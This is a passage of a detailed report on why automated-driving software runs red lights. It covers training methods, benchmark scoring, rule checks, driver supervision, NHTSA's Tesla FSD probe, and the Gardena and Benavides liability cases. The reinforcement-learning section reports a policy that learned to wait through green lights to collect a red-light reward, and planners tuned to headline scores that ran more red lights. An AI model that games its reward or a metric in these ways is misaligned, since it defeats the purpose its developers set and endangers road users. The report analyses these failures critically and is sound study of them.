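On 1,000 frames with a red light and 1,000 with a green one, the model with both remedies would plan five fewer overshoots than the baseline, a reduction of only about one in 15, and seven more false stops. That is a good trade-off if running a red light is far worse than stopping needlessly.

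The added tokens alone produced the whole reduction in overshoot. Reweighting seems to have improved the speed at the line instead, but its effect on its own is unknown without separate results. Displacement error fell by about 10% both near signals and elsewhere, so it is not evidence of a change specific to traffic lights. It rose only for stationary cars near signals, by less than 2 mm, which is too little to matter but is consistent with the observation that the method does not emphasize staying stopped.

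The combined model also matched the baseline on overshoot and displacement using only about 70% of the training sequences, though it did not match it on false stops.

#### How far to trust the difference

Sudhakar and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals. If the two models had been tested on independent samples, each would have needed roughly 20,000 red-light cases to distinguish a difference between 7.3% and 6.8% from chance. The validation set has 11,429 frames with a stop line within 40 m, but not all of them are at a red light, and many come from the same approach. Testing both models on the same frames makes the comparison more precise than this calculation suggests, but the improvement could still be partly due to chance.

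Another weakness is that the same perception system supplied the labels for both training and testing. If it mislabels a red light as green during training, the model learns the mistake. If it does so during testing, the test excludes that frame from the red-light group and doesn't count any overshoot in it.

All the tests used recorded driving from one private dataset. An overshoot rate of 7.3% does not mean the car would run 7.3% of red lights, because a real car replans many times as it approaches the line and can correct an early mistake. The rate also doesn't distinguish between a plan that ends 10 cm over the line and one that continues through the intersection. The experiment suggests that explicit labels help a little, but a developer would have to let the model drive to learn how much.

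### DriveZero: rewarding compliance

Reinforcement learning lets a policy drive in a simulator and adjusts it to favor actions that lead to higher reward. The policy learns from the results of its own decisions, so it does not depend on recordings in which careful drivers always stop. But it learns to obey red lights only if running one lowers its reward.

A badly designed reward can also teach a car to wait at green lights. Jaeger and colleagues trained a policy with a widely used reward that paid the car for standing still at a red light. Lights in CARLA have long reds and short greens, and the policy sometimes learned to wait through the green to collect the reward for the next red. In most training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached green lights.

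One reward design gives points only for progress along the route, up to a total of 100, so waiting earns none. Running a red light ends the drive and deducts one point, so the car also loses whatever it could have earned on the rest of the route. It therefore loses little by running a light close to the destination, because few points are left to earn.

#### The trade-off

*DriveZero*, from the carmaker Xiaomi, trains its planner DriveRL in simulated scenes built from nuPlan recordings. DriveRL receives the exact positions of other road users and the exact state of the traffic lights. A separate network then learns to reproduce DriveRL's driving from camera images alone. The reward function penalizes collisions and leaving the road, but not running a red light. It also adds reward for reaching a goal and favors comfort, safe distances and good lane position.

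In a separate experiment, the Xiaomi researchers examined the traffic light's role. They tested on three sets of nuPlan scenarios, with the other vehicles either repeating their recorded movements or reacting to the car. The table shows how the six scores changed.

| Change to the planner | Main set, recorded traffic | Main set, reacting traffic | Hard set, recorded | Hard set, reacting | Random set, recorded | Random set, reacting |
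|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the light's state as an input | +1.41 | +0.43 | +1.86 | +0.29 | +1.73 | +1.65 |
| Then add a reward for obeying red lights | −1.21 | −1.84 | −3.14 | −2.69 | −1.43 | −1.30 |

The red-light reward reduced the violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03%, counting only scenes in which the human driver complied. The reward also made every headline score worse.

The size of these changes is uncertain. Both experiments include a planner that receives the light's state but no red-light reward, and its scores on the same set of scenarios differ by as much as 3.5 points between the two experiments. Either the training differed in a way the researchers don't describe, or scores vary a good deal between runs. All six scores fell, but they come from a single trained policy, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. The drop in the violation rate also needs to be replicated.

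It's unclear why obeying red lights would lower the score. nuPlan measures progress relative to the human driver, so a car shouldn't lose points for waiting at the same red lights as the human. The new policy may have stopped where the human drove on, such as at a yellow or green light, or learning to obey the lights may have made it worse at something else. A false-stop rate would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers don't report one.

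Even when trained with a reward for obeying red lights, the planner still ran them in about one scene in 50. It received the correct color of every light, so misreading the lights didn't cause these violations.

#### Optimizing the headline score

A team that chose between these two planners by their nuPlan scores would pick the one that runs almost twice as many red lights, even if nobody on the team thought red lights didn't matter. Using the same scores for every routine choice among training settings, software versions or candidate paths would also favor running more red lights.

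Zhu and colleagues showed the same problem with driving direction, which NAVSIM v1 also leaves out of its score. They built 42 pairs of paths that were alike except that one path in each pair went the wrong way, for 8.8 m on average. The two paths in a pair scored almost the same. The researchers then examined planners that other groups had trained to maximize the score. Such training can worsen a behavior that the score ignores, but doesn't always. In ReCogDrive, the score rose from 0.863 to 0.905 while compliance with driving direction fell from 98.0% to 96.7%, but in NoRD both improved.

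Adding red-light compliance to the score helps only if it is weighted heavily enough. In NAVSIM v2, the top-scoring version of DriveZero already complies in 98.4% of scenes, so removing every remaining violation would raise its second-stage score by at most 1.6 points. A change that removed those violations but lost two points elsewhere would lower the score.

A better approach is to set a maximum violation rate and a maximum false-stop rate, reject every planner that exceeds either, and compare scores only among the rest. The false-stop limit is necessary because a planner could otherwise meet the violation limit by never moving the car. *DriveZero* recommends reporting the violation rate alongside the score, which would at least make the trade-off visible.

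### Checking the plan against a rule

A developer can also leave the network as it is and check its output. Before the car follows a planned path, a short program tests whether the path crosses the stop line and whether the light for that movement is red. If both are true, it replaces the path with one that stops at the line. At 50 km/h, a five-second plan covers 69 m, so the program can start braking that far before the line and stop the car at a gentle 1.4 m/s². If the car is already waiting, the program only has to keep the brakes on.

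This removes the failures in which the software has the correct signal state but plans to go anyway. It would stop a car from setting off because the car beside it moved, or because it had learned to resume after a pause. It could also have prevented the violations DriveRL committed despite receiving the correct color, provided the car still had room to stop.

A rule check cannot help if the information it uses is wrong. If perception reports the next lane's green arrow as the car's own signal, a path through the red light passes the check. Such a path also passes if the detector misses the light or the map places the stop line on the far side of the intersection. An independent detector for the check would catch some of these errors, but two detectors that use the same camera will both fail when glare or a truck hides the lamp.

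InterFuser shows that a safety check doesn't guarantee a car will stop at a red light. According to Sudhakar and colleagues, its network predicts the light's state and passes it to a rule-based safety controller. Yet in Li and colleagues' tests, InterFuser crossed on red when it started at the edge of the intersection. The published results don't show whether it misread the light or the controller failed to act.

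The rule also needs exceptions for right turns on red, for cars already inside the intersection when the light changes, and for police officers who wave a car through. Without these exceptions, the car would block traffic or disobey the officer, but each one is another way for the check to approve a wrong path.

### Reasoning about signals in words

Some models describe the scene and the applicable rule in words before they plan. This may help most with rules that are hard to program, such as a ban on turning on red posted on a temporary sign. The written description also gives engineers something to examine after a violation.

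But misreadings remain, because the model works from the same few pixels, and its path may depend only weakly on what it writes.

Planning speed is another problem. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the language-based planner ORION produced 0.9 plans per second on a data-center processor, while VAD, a conventional end-to-end planner, produced 5.7. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 15 m between plans with ORION and 2.4 m with VAD. If a light turns yellow between plans, losing 15 m of braking distance may mean the car has to stop hard instead of gently.

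Zhang and colleagues use language without the reasoning. Their software detects the lights and signs that govern the car's lane, puts them into a fixed sentence, and gives the planner that sentence encoded as numbers. Together with the extra training task, this reduced VAD's average displacement error from 0.72 m to 0.60 m and ORION's from 0.34 m to 0.26 m, and slowed both only slightly. But if the software links the wrong light to the lane, the sentence will be wrong.

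### Signals that broadcast their state

A traffic signal can transmit its state by radio. A typical message gives the current color for each movement and an estimate of when it will change, and a companion message describes which lanes belong to which movement. The car then doesn't have to find a lamp six pixels wide or see past a truck, and glare and flicker no longer matter. It also gets an estimate of how much yellow remains, which a camera can't show. These timing estimates are less reliable at signals that adjust their timing to traffic.

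A car that receives the traffic light's state by radio still has to know which lane it is in. Lanes are about 3.5 m wide, so a position error of 3 m can match the car to the neighboring lane's signal. The radio message also doesn't include a police officer's directions. During a power cut the transmitter may go silent along with the lamps, but silence could also mean that the intersection has no transmitter or that something is blocking the radio. The car also has to verify who sent each message, because a false one could send it into cross traffic.

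A car can also run a red light when its information is correct. DriveRL did so even though its inputs were as good as a perfect broadcast. A broadcast signal therefore works best with a rule check, because the broadcast prevents most misreadings and the check stops a network from acting against the signal. But few intersections have transmitters, so at most red lights a car still depends on its cameras and training.

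## What a supervising driver can catch

At Level 2, the driver is the last safeguard against running a red light. If the software misses the light or plans to drive through it, the driver is supposed to notice and brake. This works only if the driver is watching when the error happens and has enough time to react.

### How much time the driver has

A car that approaches a red light at 50 km/h and normally brakes at 3 m/s² should start braking 32 m before the line. If it doesn't, it crosses the line 2.3 seconds later. A driver who notices the failure immediately and takes 1.5 seconds to react has 11 m left when they start braking. Stopping in that distance requires braking at about 8.5 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road.

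The same driver has even less time when the car starts from a stop. If it is waiting 1.5 m behind the line and accelerates at 2 m/s², it crosses after 1.2 seconds, before the driver has touched the brake.

The driver may still prevent a collision. After 1.5 seconds, the car that moved off is travelling at only 11 km/h, and hard braking stops it about 1.3 m past the line. The table is based on emergency braking of 8 m/s² and cross traffic that passes 8 m beyond the line.

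| | Car fails to brake at 50 km/h | Stopped car moves off |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the car crosses the line | 2.3 s | 1.2 s |
| Longest reaction time that keeps it behind the line | 1.4 s | 1.1 s |
| Longest reaction time that keeps it out of cross traffic | 2.0 s | 2.8 s |

When the car starts from a standstill, a driver is therefore less likely to prevent the violation but more likely to prevent a crash with cross traffic. The driver has less room to stop for a pedestrian on the crosswalk, which often begins about a meter past the stop line.

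A reaction time of 1.5 seconds may be optimistic. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on drivers taking over from automation, puts the average takeover time at 2.72 seconds, with study means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In road tests by four manufacturers, the means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. People respond faster in urgent situations. But Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, note that much of this research times drivers from an explicit request to take over. A driver whose car is about to run a red light may get no request, and would then have to notice the error before responding.

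The time a driver has to react on the approach also depends on how the car usually brakes. If it normally slows at 1 m/s², about the rate that professional drivers use for a distant red light, it should start braking 96 m before the line. A driver who notices at that point that it hasn't, and reacts in 1.5 seconds, can still stop by braking at 1.3 m/s². In practice the driver would need longer to notice, because a second of braking at 1 m/s² slows the car by only 3.6 km/h. Still, a car that always brakes early is much easier to supervise than one that often brakes late.

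A stopped car gives no comparable early sign. It also normally starts moving when the light turns green, so a driver who has glanced away may take the movement to mean the light has changed.

### NHTSA's question about supervision

NHTSA accepts that an FSD driver remains fully responsible for the driving, including obeying traffic laws. The main question in its PE25012 investigation is whether FSD's unexpected actions "forestall the driver's supervision", so investigators are examining whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. When a car sets off on red from a standstill, for example, an attentive driver with ordinary reactions cannot keep it behind the line.

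In its December 2025 information request, NHTSA also defined the alleged defect to include cases in which FSD did not give the driver "accurate, conspicuous, and timely" indications of what it was going to do. The agency could therefore object to how FSD communicates with the driver as well as to how it drives.

There are precedents for treating poor supervision as a safety defect. When Tesla recalled Autopilot in 2023, it concluded that the system's controls may sometimes be insufficient for driver assistance that needs constant supervision, according to a 2024 NHTSA document. NHTSA's investigation of Smart Summon, which moves a parked car toward its owner, also covers crashes in which the operator has too little time to react, according to the agency's *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025).

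For each FSD incident, NHTSA asks whether the car issued an alert or a "Take Over Immediately" request, how long before the violation, and how fast the car was going. For crashes, Tesla must also report the signal state shown on the screen, whether the car indicated its planned maneuver, whether it classified the driver as attentive, and whether it detected hands on the wheel. Tesla must assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened and supply any studies of how drivers respond to such errors.

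Another question covers every alert that FSD gives when it takes an action that may violate a traffic law, including how soon the alert follows detection, how long it lasts and whether it gets louder. The list may be short, because the software can warn about running a red light only if it detects that it is about to do so, and it won't detect this if it has misread the light as green. If it reads the color correctly but plans to cross anyway, it could warn the driver, but a rule check that kept the brakes on would be better.

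The signal state shown on the car's screen may help the driver as the car approaches a light. If the screen shows green and the real light is red, the driver can notice the mistake before the car should start braking. But the driver has to look away from the road to compare them, and a red light on the screen doesn't guarantee that the car will stop.

An alert's design affects whether a driver notices it. In its separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, NHTSA wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

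### How well people supervise automation

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant recent experiment. In a driving simulator at the Technical University of Munich, 45 people used a hands-free Level 2 system on a city commute. Each person made five 25-minute drives, a day or two apart. The system handled traffic lights, pedestrians and road signs, and a camera-based monitor warned drivers who looked away for too long.

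For 22 of the drivers, the system worked perfectly until near the end of the last drive. For the other 23, the system reached its limits five times on every drive, each time sounding an alert and handing over control four seconds later. Near the end of the last drive, the system failed without an alert for both groups. The car ignored a 10 km/h speed limit sign and a construction barricade 50 m beyond it, while the display still showed the system as active. At 30 km/h, drivers had about 5.8 seconds from the sign to the barricade.

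| | No earlier limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits on every drive (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Three of the 45 drivers hit a large, visible obstacle even though they had more than twice as long to react as the driver in the 50 km/h example. Drivers who had experienced announced system limits reacted significantly faster. They also reported less trust in the system, which suggests that seeing it work flawlessly had made the other drivers less ready to intervene.

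The problem is probably smaller than the number of drivers who acted only after the sign suggests, because some may have been watching to see whether the car would brake. A red light is also a more familiar reason to pay attention than a barricade. Most participants were young men. Nkusi and colleagues also recruited the two groups months apart, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

#### What driver monitoring can enforce

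The monitor in the Munich experiment warned drivers when they looked away from the road for five seconds straight, the limit in UN Regulation No. 171, or for a total of ten seconds in any 30. Drivers in both groups still looked away about 20% of the time, including glances at the dashboard. If errors began at random moments, about one in five would begin while the driver was looking away.

A five-second limit on looking away is too long to prevent a car from running a red light. A driver could look down just before a stopped car moved off, and the car would cross the line almost four seconds before the monitor issued its first warning. A much shorter limit would produce constant warnings in ordinary driving. Nkusi and colleagues suggest that monitors also track how often a driver looks away for more than about one second, and adapt their warnings to that history. But even a camera that detects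 a driver looking straight ahead can't establish that the driver has noticed the light is still red.

Drivers also learn how to avoid a monitor's warnings. A month-long field study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that many drivers using Tesla's Autopilot quickly learned the timing of its attention reminders. In the same research program, people using Volvo's Pilot Assist were much more likely to check their phones or eat than when they drove unassisted. Some multitasked more as they grew used to the system, while others did so from the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. These were earlier systems, and a nudge of the steering wheel is less likely to prevent a warning when a camera tracks the driver's eyes.

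A company's promises can also affect how closely drivers supervise the car. In 2025 Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Tesla about a feature that the agency feared would encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. She cited public statements by Tesla and its representatives that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and that the system would nag drivers less. A more recent Tesla advertisement featured a 93-year-old driver, while the fine print still required the driver to watch the road. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, points out that the people who most need such a system may be least able to supervise it.

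#### Showing the driver what the car will do

Showing drivers the car's next move might give them more time. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which projecting the planned path onto the windshield improved drivers' responses to silent failures. At a red light, a path extending through the intersection could reveal the mistake before the car moves. But if the network's output changes to "go" only a tenth of a second before the car moves, the display would give little warning.

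*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) also recommends communicating the car's intentions. In its simulator experiment, 24 people supervised automated steering while the car overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h. On every automated run, the car steered toward a motorcycle without warning, and the driver had to correct it. Drivers felt less in control when the car's intentions didn't match theirs or when the steering wheel resisted them. But participants knew that the system might fail, and it failed on every automated run, so the experiment can't measure how people respond to a rare error after weeks of good performance.

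### The case that drivers catch most errors

A red light is often visible from well over 100 m away, and a driver who feels uneasy can brake at any time without waiting for the car to fail. The 32 m example is close to a worst case, in which the driver trusts the car until the last reasonable moment.

Recordings from real roads also show drivers acting on their own initiative. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models, and analyzed 6,206 that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, drivers began to intervene before the system switched off.

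Experience may improve supervision. In an older experiment described by InsideEVs, researchers placed a toy bear in view on the road and measured how well drivers noticed it. Drivers familiar with Level 2 systems did best when the system was on, while unfamiliar drivers did worst when it was on. This suggests that regular use does not always make drivers less attentive.

The small number of red-light reports in PE25012 also fits this view, but rare errors or low reporting would explain it equally well.

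The takeover recordings are weaker evidence than they seem. Pressing the brake often switches the system off, so it is unsurprising that many drivers acted first. A collection of takeovers also leaves out every error the driver missed. Wang and Zhou excluded stops at red lights from their analysis, which they treated as planned stops that the systems could not perform themselves.

Their data also show that danger can keep growing after a driver intervenes. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Measuring reaction time only until the foot touches the pedal therefore leaves out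 part of the delay.

#### The data that would settle it

Tesla could settle the question by counting every red light at which FSD would have entered the intersection if the driver had not intervened. For each one, it would need to record whether the driver intervened before the stop line, after it or not at all, how long the driver took, and where the driver was looking. The catch rate is the number of entries that drivers prevented divided by the number the software would have made.

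Drivers sometimes intervene when the car was about to brake anyway. Engineers could identify these cases by rerunning the software from just before the driver acted and checking whether the car would have stopped. Unreported interventions matter as much as crashes for this calculation, but NHTSA's request focuses on complaints, field reports and other recorded incidents, which may not include a driver who presses the brake and drives on. A letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026) criticizes Tesla's safety statistics as misleading and incomplete, and complains of dangerous gaps in the agency's own data collection.

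The catch rate should be measured separately for moving and stopped cars. Suppose FSD would run 1,000 red lights without intervention, 900 by failing to brake and 100 by starting from a stop. If drivers caught 98% of the failures to brake but only 40% of the starts from a stop, the overall catch rate would be 92%, and 60 of the 78 violations they missed would be starts from a stop.

Roads could become safer even if drivers caught a smaller share of the software's errors. If the software would run 1,000 red lights and drivers missed 5% of these errors, 50 violations would remain. If better software made only 100 such errors but drivers had grown complacent and missed 20%, 20 would remain. Complacency would cancel the improvement only if drivers missed 50% of the errors, ten times the original rate.

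### Asking the driver before proceeding

Tesla's early signal control, a forerunner of the version tested in Madison, required the driver to approve each crossing with the accelerator or the Autopilot stalk, which reduced the need for fast reactions. According to the release notes, *Traffic Light and Stop Sign control (BETA)*, the system slowed the car for every light it detected, including blinking yellow lights and lights that were off, and did not attempt turns at intersections.

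According to the notes, the feature would control the car "more naturally" as Tesla learned from its fleet. By the time of the Madison tests, it no longer needed the driver's permission to follow another vehicle through a green light. FSD goes further and proceeds by itself, so the driver has to prevent mistakes rather than give permission.

| Situation | What early signal control asks of the driver | What FSD asks of the driver |
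|---|---|---|
| Green light | Check the light and confirm, or the car stops | Watch |
| Waiting at a red light | Withhold confirmation until green | Be ready to brake within about a second |
| Red light that the software has not detected | Brake; the failure to slow is a clear sign of error | Brake; at first the car behaves as it would at a green light |
| Red light that the software has read as green | Withhold confirmation, and the car stops | Brake |

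The early design handles inattention better. If nobody confirms, the car stays at the line, so an inattentive driver causes a delay instead of a violation. The design also makes a missed light easier to notice on the approach, because the car should slow at every signal whatever its color.

But the driver has to confirm every green light, and may start doing so out of habit. The light can also change after the driver confirms it and before the car reaches the line, so the software has to keep checking. Slowing for green lights also surprises drivers behind.

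Some evidence suggests that small tasks keep drivers involved. Drivers whose systems allow some manual steering are more inclined to take an active role, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. In the Munich experiment, one of the announced limits was starting from a complete stop at a red light, and the group that encountered these limits reacted faster later on. The experiment can't separate the effect of that handover from those of the others, and steering along with a system is different from pressing a pedal at each intersection.

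A compromise would be to let the car cross green lights by itself but require the driver to press the pedal before it leaves a standstill at the front of the queue. The car could no longer set off on red without the driver's confirmation. Alternatively, the car could sound an alert and wait two seconds before moving. In the earlier example, a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds could then brake before the car moved. This would add a two-second delay at every green light where the car was first in line, and drivers might learn to ignore the alert because the car would nearly always be right to go.

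## Who answers for a violation at Level 2, at Level 3 and without a driver

If a car runs a red light, hits another car and injures that car's driver, officials must decide who committed the traffic offence, who pays for the injury, and whether the car that ran the light has a safety defect. Different officials decide these questions under different rules, and they can hold different parties responsible.

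| Who was driving | Traffic offence | Payment for the harm | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human with a Level 2 system | The human | The human's insurer, and the manufacturer if a defect contributed | Covers the software and how well it keeps the human attentive |
| Level 3 system | Varies by country; the human often has a defence | In Germany and the UK, an insurer first, which may then claim from the manufacturer | Covers the software and how it hands over control |
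| Level 4 system with nobody at the wheel | The company, where the law names one | The company or its insurer | Covers the whole driving system |

### Level 2: one event, two kinds of fault

At Level 2 the driver commits the offence, as NHTSA accepts in its investigation of FSD. Police in most US states don't have to prove that a driver meant to run a red light, so the driver isn't excused even if the software caused the violation.

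The agency can still treat the same event as evidence of a defect, because the driver and the car's design can both be at fault. The traffic offence concerns only what one driver did or failed to do over a few seconds, whereas a defect is something the company designed into every car of that type, often years earlier.

US defect law has long protected careless owners as well as careful ones. In a 1975 case about broken truck wheels, General Motors blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks. The appeals court held that a part can be defective if it fails under abuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. It wrote that the law's protection was "not limited to careful drivers who fastidiously observed speed limits". NHTSA (2016) applied this principle to automated driving in an enforcement bulletin, saying that unreasonable risks from predictable abuse may be safety defects. It is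 predictable that some drivers will stop watching the road because the car usually drives well.

The bulletin also counts software as vehicle equipment. A record of failures on the road can be enough to establish a defect, even if the agency hasn't found the engineering cause. That helps when a trained network has no readable signal state and even its developers can't say why the car moved off at a red light. The number of failures must be more than trivial, but they need not affect a large share of the cars. When the cause is known, the agency can find a defect before anything has failed on the road.

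The defect must also pose an unreasonable risk, which is a judgment about future harm. If the hazard is serious enough, courts have accepted that even a very small number of expected injuries is unreasonable. The bulletin also allows comparison with the failure rate of similar vehicles, which could help a manufacturer whose cars run red lights less often than its competitors' do.

An offence and a defect can also occur separately. Tesla's 2023 recall of FSD Beta covered driving through stale yellow lights, which is legal in most states. Conversely, a driver who overrides a working system by pressing the accelerator at a red light commits an offence, but investigators learn little about the software from it.

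### Why red lights attract investigators

Red-light violations are easier to turn into a defect case than late lane changes, because the traffic code defines what counts as running a red light. To count late lane changes as failures, an investigator must first defend a definition of "too late", which depends on the traffic, the speed and the driver's taste.

Running a red light is also easier to prove than a dangerous lane change. A dashboard camera may show the traffic light and the car in the same picture, and the city's signal controller may have recorded when each light changed. To show that a lane change was dangerous, investigators need the positions and speeds of several vehicles.

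The driver's chance to intervene may matter most. During a slow lane change, a driver can usually steer back. When a stopped car sets off on red, even an attentive driver may be unable to keep it behind the line, so the manufacturer cannot fully answer the complaint by citing the driver's duty to supervise. NHTSA's investigation also covers lane changes into oncoming traffic, some of which gave the driver little notice. Those cases are similar to running a red light in most respects, since the rule is clear and the driver has little time to react.

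### The Gardena crash

On December 29, 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, a suburb of Los Angeles, and ran a red light on a local street at 74 mph. It struck a Honda Civic and killed the two people inside, Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez.

Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He appeared to be the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash in which the driver was using a partially automated driving system (Krisher and Dazio, 2022). He pleaded not guilty, then changed his plea to no contest. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years, but a judge sentenced him to two years of probation (Autobody News, *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*). In December 2023 the court ordered him to pay the victims' families more than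 $23,000 (Fortune, *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000*, 2023).

Lorena Ochoa, Alcazar Lopez's wife, blamed both the driver and Tesla and thought probation was too lenient. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith told the Associated Press that the law has to balance two correct arguments. One is that people should be held responsible for failing to control a two-ton vehicle, and the other is that nothing suggested this driver meant to kill anyone. In a civil case, Smith said, one can argue that Tesla's engineers should know people will rely too much on such systems. The interview appears in the Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023).

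The families sued the driver, Aziz Riad, and Tesla. According to Reuters' *Tesla settles two 2019 California autopilot crash lawsuits* (2025), Tesla settled with the plaintiffs on confidential terms in September 2025, weeks before trial, while the case against Aziz Riad and some other defendants continued. As a result, no jury decided whether a defect in Autopilot contributed to the crash.

Autopilot could not stop for red lights when the Gardena crash happened, because Tesla first released its traffic-light feature in 2020. The car therefore did not misread the signal as an FSD car might. The argument for a defect was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on streets with signals it could not obey. A lawyer for Alcazar Lopez's family said that restricting Autopilot to controlled-access highways would likely have prevented the crash.

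### Benavides v. Tesla

The crash behind *Benavides v. Tesla* also happened in 2019, on April 25, at a T-intersection in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving home in a Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph, left the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

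In June 2025, before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom set out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Many of them count against the driver, McGee. Autopilot's cruise control had limited the car to 45 mph on that road, and he pressed the accelerator to go faster. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, a distance the car would cover in about 11 seconds at 62 mph. An attentive driver could have stopped in that time without braking hard. McGee also knew that responding to stop signs and red lights was his job.

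Other facts count against Tesla. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not brake or warn him about any of them. In the three months he had owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut itself off because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and kept using Autopilot. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have led to another.

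#### Why the driver's fault did not end the case

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole legal cause of the crash. Bloom rejected that argument because Florida law allows an injury to have several causes, and each must be a substantial factor but not necessarily the main one. The plaintiffs' experts said that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and that McGee would probably have been more attentive if Tesla had limited where the system worked or monitored drivers better. Bloom decided only that a jury could reasonably accept the experts' view.

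Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

On the claim about warnings, Tesla said that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking at the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which might not be obvious to someone who had heard Tesla's claims about it. McGee had called the system a "copilot". A captain can be responsible for a flight and still expect the copilot to step in, so Bloom found that McGee's admission of responsibility did not settle what he expected the car to do.

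She dismissed two other claims, for defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, but let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. Fortune (2025) quotes her ruling that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life".

#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Its share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The plaintiffs had already settled with McGee (WYSU, 2025), so the verdict does not show what he paid. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

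Juries had sided with Tesla before *Benavides*. In 2023 the company won its first trial over an Autopilot crash, in which nobody died, and then a trial over a fatal crash in Riverside County, California, in which the driver had been drinking (Fortune, 2023). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that *Benavides* was different because the victims were outside the car. A bystander has not agreed to any warnings or chosen to use the system, so a jury may be less willing to leave the whole loss with the driver.

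Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was pending in the summer of 2026, according to a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), and no ruling has been reported since.

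The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and three other trade groups support Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that Florida law judges a car by the technology of the year it was made, and that in 2019 carmakers did not commonly restrict where driver-assistance systems worked, watch drivers with cameras or brake automatically for hazards outside the lane. They add that ordinary buyers would not have expected these features, and that automatic braking for such hazards can make a car stop for things that aren't there. The groups warn that punishing a company for adding one safety feature without adding others will discourage it from adding any.

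The argument is weaker for emergency braking, because one of the plaintiffs' own experts would not say conclusively that it should have worked in this crash. It is stronger for limiting the system to suitable roads. The plaintiffs' experts testified that General Motors already did this with Super Cruise, so the technology existed, and Tesla's own manual told drivers not to use Autosteer on roads like this one. The brief says McGee overrode every safety feature, but when Bloom ruled in 2025, the parties still disputed whether pressing the accelerator disabled automatic braking.

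The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which they say is Florida's legal limit. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reports this in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That cut would reduce the total to about $170 million and leave Tesla's share of the blame unchanged. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor could reintroduce it.

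In the same case, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered them. Bloom penalized the company in October 2025 for "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek. Without such data, a driver or victim may be unable to show what the software detected.

Neither case involved a system that was supposed to stop for signals but failed to. In a similar case about FSD, the consumer-expectations test should favor the victim more, because FSD is designed to stop at red lights and usually does. The manufacturer could still argue that it told the driver to expect mistakes. If the appeals court held that a driver's obvious carelessness ends the manufacturer's liability, the ruling would help Tesla most where the driver had plenty of time to act, and less where a waiting car suddenly set off.

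### Level 3: the system has to obey the signal

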